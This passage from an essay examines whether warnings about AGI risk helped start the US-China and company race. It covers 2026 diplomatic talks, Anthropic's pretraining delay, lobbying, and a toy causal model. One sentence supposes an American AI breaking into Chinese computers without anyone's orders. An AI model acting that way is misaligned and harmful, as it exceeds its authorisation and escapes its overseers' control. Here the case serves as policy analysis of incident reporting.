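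The Americans did not take up the offer. In February 2026 their delegation at the summit in India urged allies to reject global governance of AI. China went ahead without them and in July formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, Asia Times reported. These may have won China friends and customers, but an agreement to restrain AGI would need the United States.

### Three summits in 2026

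Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Their delegations talked about a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Rivals can discuss this more easily than their own projects, because neither gains from letting a terrorist use its AI.

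In July the follow-up talks were still only planned. *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, said both governments were worried about the risks from each other's increasingly powerful models. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

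Xi accepted the idea during his visit to Washington that week. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two countries agreed to create a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

Such a channel avoids much of the difficulty of verification, because governments only have to warn each other, not accept limits. It could be useful if, for example, an American AI broke into Chinese computers without anyone's orders and Chinese officials took it for an attack by the American government. But a government that had lost control of an AI might not want to admit it to a rival. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count. Nearly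 two months later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement covers more than the Lima one, but Bessent described it loosely, applying it to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should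 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rival would also find compliance hard to check, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves its targets.

It is hard to tell how much the governments said about superintelligence, because the Trump administration uses that word for all AI. The phrase about human judgment being "in command" could refer to AI that escapes its makers or just to soldiers who approve targets. Xi's position was a little clearer. In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

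Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw these rules as a test of the improved relations. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since the agreement did not involve either country slowing down.

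### A delay of six weeks

Competition with China also limits how far American companies are willing to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve AI more slowly. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to safety work.

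Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. By those figures, Anthropic gave up between a ninth and a quarter of the American lead. He thought the risks depended on the societies that govern AI as well as on the people who build it, and proposed principles for legislation. But he considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, the lead over China limits how much time American companies can spend on safety, much as the leading team's lead limits it in the 2013 race model.

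Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought a lead of that size was far too short. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, did not believe researchers were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. It thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China, which the essay hardly discussed. The group wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

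The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. Amodei thinks the work can fit within the American lead, in which case the United States can do without a treaty, while Lifland's group thinks no plausible lead is long enough. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If he is right, an American pause that let China catch up before any agreement was reached might make China less willing to agree to anything.

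Some of the people who best understand what AGI could do have asked for an agreement instead of a crash programme. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes the letter and proposes domestic rules for pacing development.

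### Why the governments talked

Ordinary diplomacy explains much of the timing. The Geneva talks came out of a summit that Biden and Xi held to repair relations, and the two leaders made the promise about nuclear weapons at another summit. In 2026 the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University, the trade talks offered a stable channel because the negotiators already met fairly often. The analysis predicted that they would also discuss export controls, but the American proposal in September left that subject out.

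Diplomatic routine does not explain why AI was on the agenda, though. The 2023 warnings may have helped put it there the first time, since China had just signed the Bletchley declaration when Biden and Xi agreed to talk. By 2026 officials were worried about what the newest models could do and did not need scientists' warnings to alert them. Actual incidents are most likely to have influenced the alert channel. Bessent proposed it nine days before the White House accord that Basu saw as a response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. But Trump and Xi had discussed guardrails in May, and no public statement ties the channel to a particular failure.

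Bessent thought China was negotiating because it was behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government could negotiate for any of these reasons without being very afraid of an accident.

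In June, between the first two summits, Bessent, the chief American negotiator on AI, said America's "biggest risk" on the technology was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An official with that view can readily agree to an alert channel or to human control of weapons, because neither reduces his country's lead. He would have much less reason to accept a limit on how powerful an AI either country could build, and by early December 2026 neither government had publicly agreed to one.

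## How much the warnings caused

By December 2026 American companies were racing each other to AGI, Chinese companies were close behind, and the two governments were competing over AI in general. This competition followed years of warnings, but it may have had other causes, including visible progress in AI, rivalry and lobbying by companies, and a hostility between the United States and China that predates official talk of AGI.

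### Visible progress in AI

Advances in AI best explain when officials paid attention. AlphaGo impressed politicians in Beijing, and The Wire China says American claims of a race with China to AGI began with the release of ChatGPT. In January 2025 TIME quoted a supporter of Biden's last chip rules as saying that OpenAI's o3 model had led many people in Washington to expect AGI sooner. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, and Trump called it a "wake-up call", according to Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*.

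AI progress does not explain what officials did once they were paying attention. After ChatGPT, Britain set up a safety institute and Washington tightened its chip controls. Progress also can't explain why anyone was trying to build AGI before there was much progress to see. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman recalled that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort.

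### Company rivalry and lobbying

Long before ChatGPT, companies had commercial reasons to compete for AI researchers, whether or not they believed in superintelligence. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy, and the Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Hinton then held an auction, in which Google and Baidu pushed the price to $44 million. Hinton's team ended the auction there because they preferred to work for Google.

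Company lobbying helps explain why American policy has been so friendly to industry. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favour regulation until he brings up China, and then want American companies to win. Lawfare noted that advertisements for a ban on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

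But officials did not believe everything companies told them. According to a New Yorker investigation, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when they asked for his source, he said "I've heard things". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

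This is close to what people who feared a race wanted to avoid. Somebody told national security officials that a rival state was rushing to build AGI, and asked them to fund an American response. The officials checked the claim, found no evidence for it, and are not known to have provided the money. They might have reacted differently to a more credible source, or to the same claim after ChatGPT's release.

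By January 2025 Altman had a more receptive audience in Trump. According to The Japan Times (2025), he told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's presidency. If this was the first Trump had heard that AGI was coming, he heard it from someone who was building it and wanted his support.

Lobbying is a poor explanation for the chip export controls. Anthropic wanted them tightened, but Nvidia called them "misguided", and the trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stronger ones. Lobbying also doesn't explain why mentioning China works so well. Lobbyists could use the rivalry because officials already believed in it.

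### Hostility between the United States and China

Americans were comparing AI to Cold War contests well before the extinction-risk warnings of 2023. After China published its AI plan in 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank sponsored an article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. In July 2019, The Intercept complained that such comparisons could "goad us into another nationalist tech race", and asked what exactly the United States was supposed to beat China at. The trade war between the two countries also began in earnest during Trump's first term, and later "expanded and focused on AI under Biden", according to GZERO Media (2024).

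The Wire China (2025) describes how the US chip export controls of October 2022 set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths. Talk of a race can also weaken people who want restraint. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump published his AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

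The older hostility between the United States and China explains why Americans see China as the rival and why they turned to trade restrictions. It does not explain why AI became more important than other technologies, or why some officials came to think that whoever lost could never recover. Countries can compete over telecoms equipment for decades without believing that a loss would be permanent.

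### The warnings and the ideas they spread

AI-risk writing is the most likely source of the belief that the loser of a race to AGI could never recover. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that, after ChatGPT, the idea became popular in American policy circles that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got it first a decisive strategic advantage. Shulman and Armstrong had written in 2011 about a sudden leap and lasting dominance. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also finds that Washington's strategy rests on the belief in a permanent advantage. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to sell China more powerful chips, former Biden officials objected. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that their concerns depended on superintelligence being imminent.

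But officials who rejected these ideas talked about a race just as much. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks thought winning meant getting the world to use American technology. The competition did not ease when people who doubted the idea of a decisive advantage took charge, but its methods changed. Biden's officials had tried to keep advanced chips from China, while Trump's wanted to sell more American technology abroad. So the ideas probably affected how Washington competed more than whether it did.

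### A simple way to measure the effect

Suppose a government that hears and believes a warning about AGI has a 50% chance of starting a crash programme within ten years. Without the warning, it might have a 40% chance, because it would learn much the same from products and the press. The warning then raises the chance by 10 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

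If a warned government starts a programme, the warning was probably not the reason. Of every 50 warned governments that raced, 40 would have raced anyway, so the chance that the warning caused any one of them to race is one in five.

The result depends on how long silence could have lasted. Assume that a government which knows about AGI has the same chance of starting a programme each year, about 7%, which adds up to 50% over ten years. If silence would have kept it uninformed for the first *d* of those years, its chance without the warning is

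1 − 0.5^((10 − d)/10).

| Years silence would have lasted | Chance of a programme without the warning | Added by the warning | Share of warned governments' programmes due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| 2.6 | 40% | 10 points | 20% |
| 4.9 | 30% | 20 points | 40% |
| 8.5 | 10% | 40 points | 80% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 50 points | 100% |

In this model, a warning also brings any programme forward by as many years as silence would have lasted.

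The open letter of March 2023 came four months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT would have alerted governments anyway, the letter added about one point. A warning at the start of 2013 would have come almost ten years before ChatGPT and could have added nearly 50 points if officials had believed it. The White House set such a warning aside in 2016. If officials in 2013 had a one-in-ten chance of believing the warning, it would have added about 5 points, or only about one if AlphaGo would have alerted them in 2016 anyway.

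The fear of starting a race was therefore most reasonable for a warning that officials would believe long before they could see the evidence themselves. It is hard to find a date when AI-risk researchers could have given such a warning. They had little credibility in 2013, when a warning would have come early enough. By 2023 they had gained credibility, but officials could already see the evidence in products on sale.

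The model leaves out two things that could change the result. A warning about danger might make a government less likely to race, particularly if companies have already told it what it could gain from AGI. If the warning cut the chance of racing from 40% to 30%, its effect would be minus 10 percentage points. The model also assumes that ChatGPT would have appeared when it did regardless of what anyone wrote about AI risk, which is doubtful because AI-risk writing helped inspire the people who founded OpenAI.

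### The case that the fear was right

The best argument for the fear is that AI-risk writing helped start a race by persuading founders and investors that AGI was possible and enormously important. Grace recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in 2009 only about twenty people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be worried about AI. When so few people took AGI seriously, a small community could greatly influence those who did.

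DeepMind was the first of the companies. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and his two co-founders were looking for money to build AGI, which interested few investors. All three had connections to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who was also an early funder of MIRI, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into DeepMind. Hassabis later told Elon Musk that a colony on Mars would not protect people from superintelligent machines, which could follow them there. Musk had not thought of this, and he soon invested too.

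OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Altman has since said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

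The emails between OpenAI's founders show how fear of a rival can drive people who are worried about safety. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. He had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". The same habit of overestimating rivals led to the belief in a missile gap. Altman had promised in his first message to support all regulation, so he was not trying to keep AI away from governments.

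In 2021 Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, which they thought had become too commercial. Amodei had ties to effective altruism, and the group planned to build AI under very tight controls. So people worried about AI risk helped start three of the companies now competing to build AGI. Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that some of the people who profess the greatest fear of AI are also the keenest to build it.

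As early as 2017, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind had a comfortable lead, which would have let it take its time over anything dangerous, until OpenAI became a close competitor. Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI its largest grant to date, partly to get Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* also says that OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind.

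Several of Hoffman's readers disagreed. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had AI laboratories before OpenAI existed, and one reader thought AlphaGo had done far more to start a race, especially in Asia. This is a good objection to blaming OpenAI, but a weaker defence of AI-risk writing as a whole, because DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, got its first major investor through Yudkowsky.

One forum contributor at first rejected the claim that the AI safety community had in effect created OpenAI, then changed their mind. They noted that Bostrom and others had convinced Musk that AI mattered, and that Max Tegmark had praised OpenAI's founding in a 2017 book. They still thought that some company would eventually have challenged DeepMind anyway, perhaps with a different sales pitch and timetable. That seems likely after 2012, when large companies were already bidding millions for a three-person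 team. The first investment in DeepMind would have been harder to replace, because there was no such market for AI teams in 2010.

AI-risk writing may also have reached officials through people and money. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the organisations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer's account is more credible on this point because Open Philanthropy is its main funder, which gives it a reason to be gentle. The account shows that these groups had access, but it can't show that officials would have thought differently without them.

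*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the broader accusation that AI companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of existential risk to get the military to adopt AI faster, weakening long-established safety standards. It mainly blames the companies, though, and they would have a commercial motive to push for military adoption even if nobody had warned about extinction.

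The founders' stories support a broader fear, that warning anyone about AGI could start a race. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field's quiet approach, meant partly to avoid sparking a race to superintelligence, "wasn't paranoid", because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate OpenAI's founding. But keeping the warnings from governments would not have prevented that, since Musk did not need a government briefing to learn about AI risk. Someone who wanted to prevent OpenAI would have had to stop Bostrom from publishing, or at least keep his book away from wealthy potential founders.

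### The case that the fear was wrong or beside the point

Governments heard about superintelligence in 2016 and about extinction risk in 2023, and did not visibly start building AGI either time, which counts against the fear. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum essay from March 2025, argues that governments had so far treated AI as a security matter only because it was useful to the military, without considering the full potential of AGI. The essay predicts that governments will want to control AGI once they understand it, and warns that this would make the race worse. But it also notes that many people were already telling officials to pay attention to AI, so one more would make little difference.

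This may understate how much the idea of AGI influenced Biden's officials after ChatGPT's release. It fits the earlier period better, and it fits Trump's advisers, who doubted that AGI was near.

People who feared a race between states may also have worried about the wrong competitors. Companies would still be racing if no official in Washington or Beijing had ever heard of AGI, because Google would have had reason to respond to ChatGPT and DeepSeek would have had reason to catch up with OpenAI. Governments would probably have granted fewer permits and restricted fewer chips, and China's companies might be closer to America's as a result.

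Some people who once held a version of the fear have given it up. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion about whether companies should keep AGI secret, one contributor wrote that they used to think announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now expected rivals to race about as hard as they could regardless. The contributor thought the Chinese government would find out what American companies had built even if the American public did not, much as Soviet spies had learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress knew nothing.

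Another participant pointed out that American companies probably could not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union had. An announcement might show rivals which research direction worked and help them raise very large investments. A third person replied that investors and people in the industry probably knew roughly what was happening anyway. If so, secrecy would mainly keep the news from outsiders who might demand more caution.

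The contributor's later opinion concerns a race that was already under way, so it does not show that the original fear was mistaken. In the model above, silence would last almost no time if a government had rivals' spies in its laboratories and chatbots on its officials' phones. Someone could reasonably have worried about alerting governments in 2012 and stopped worrying by 2025 without having been wrong on either date.
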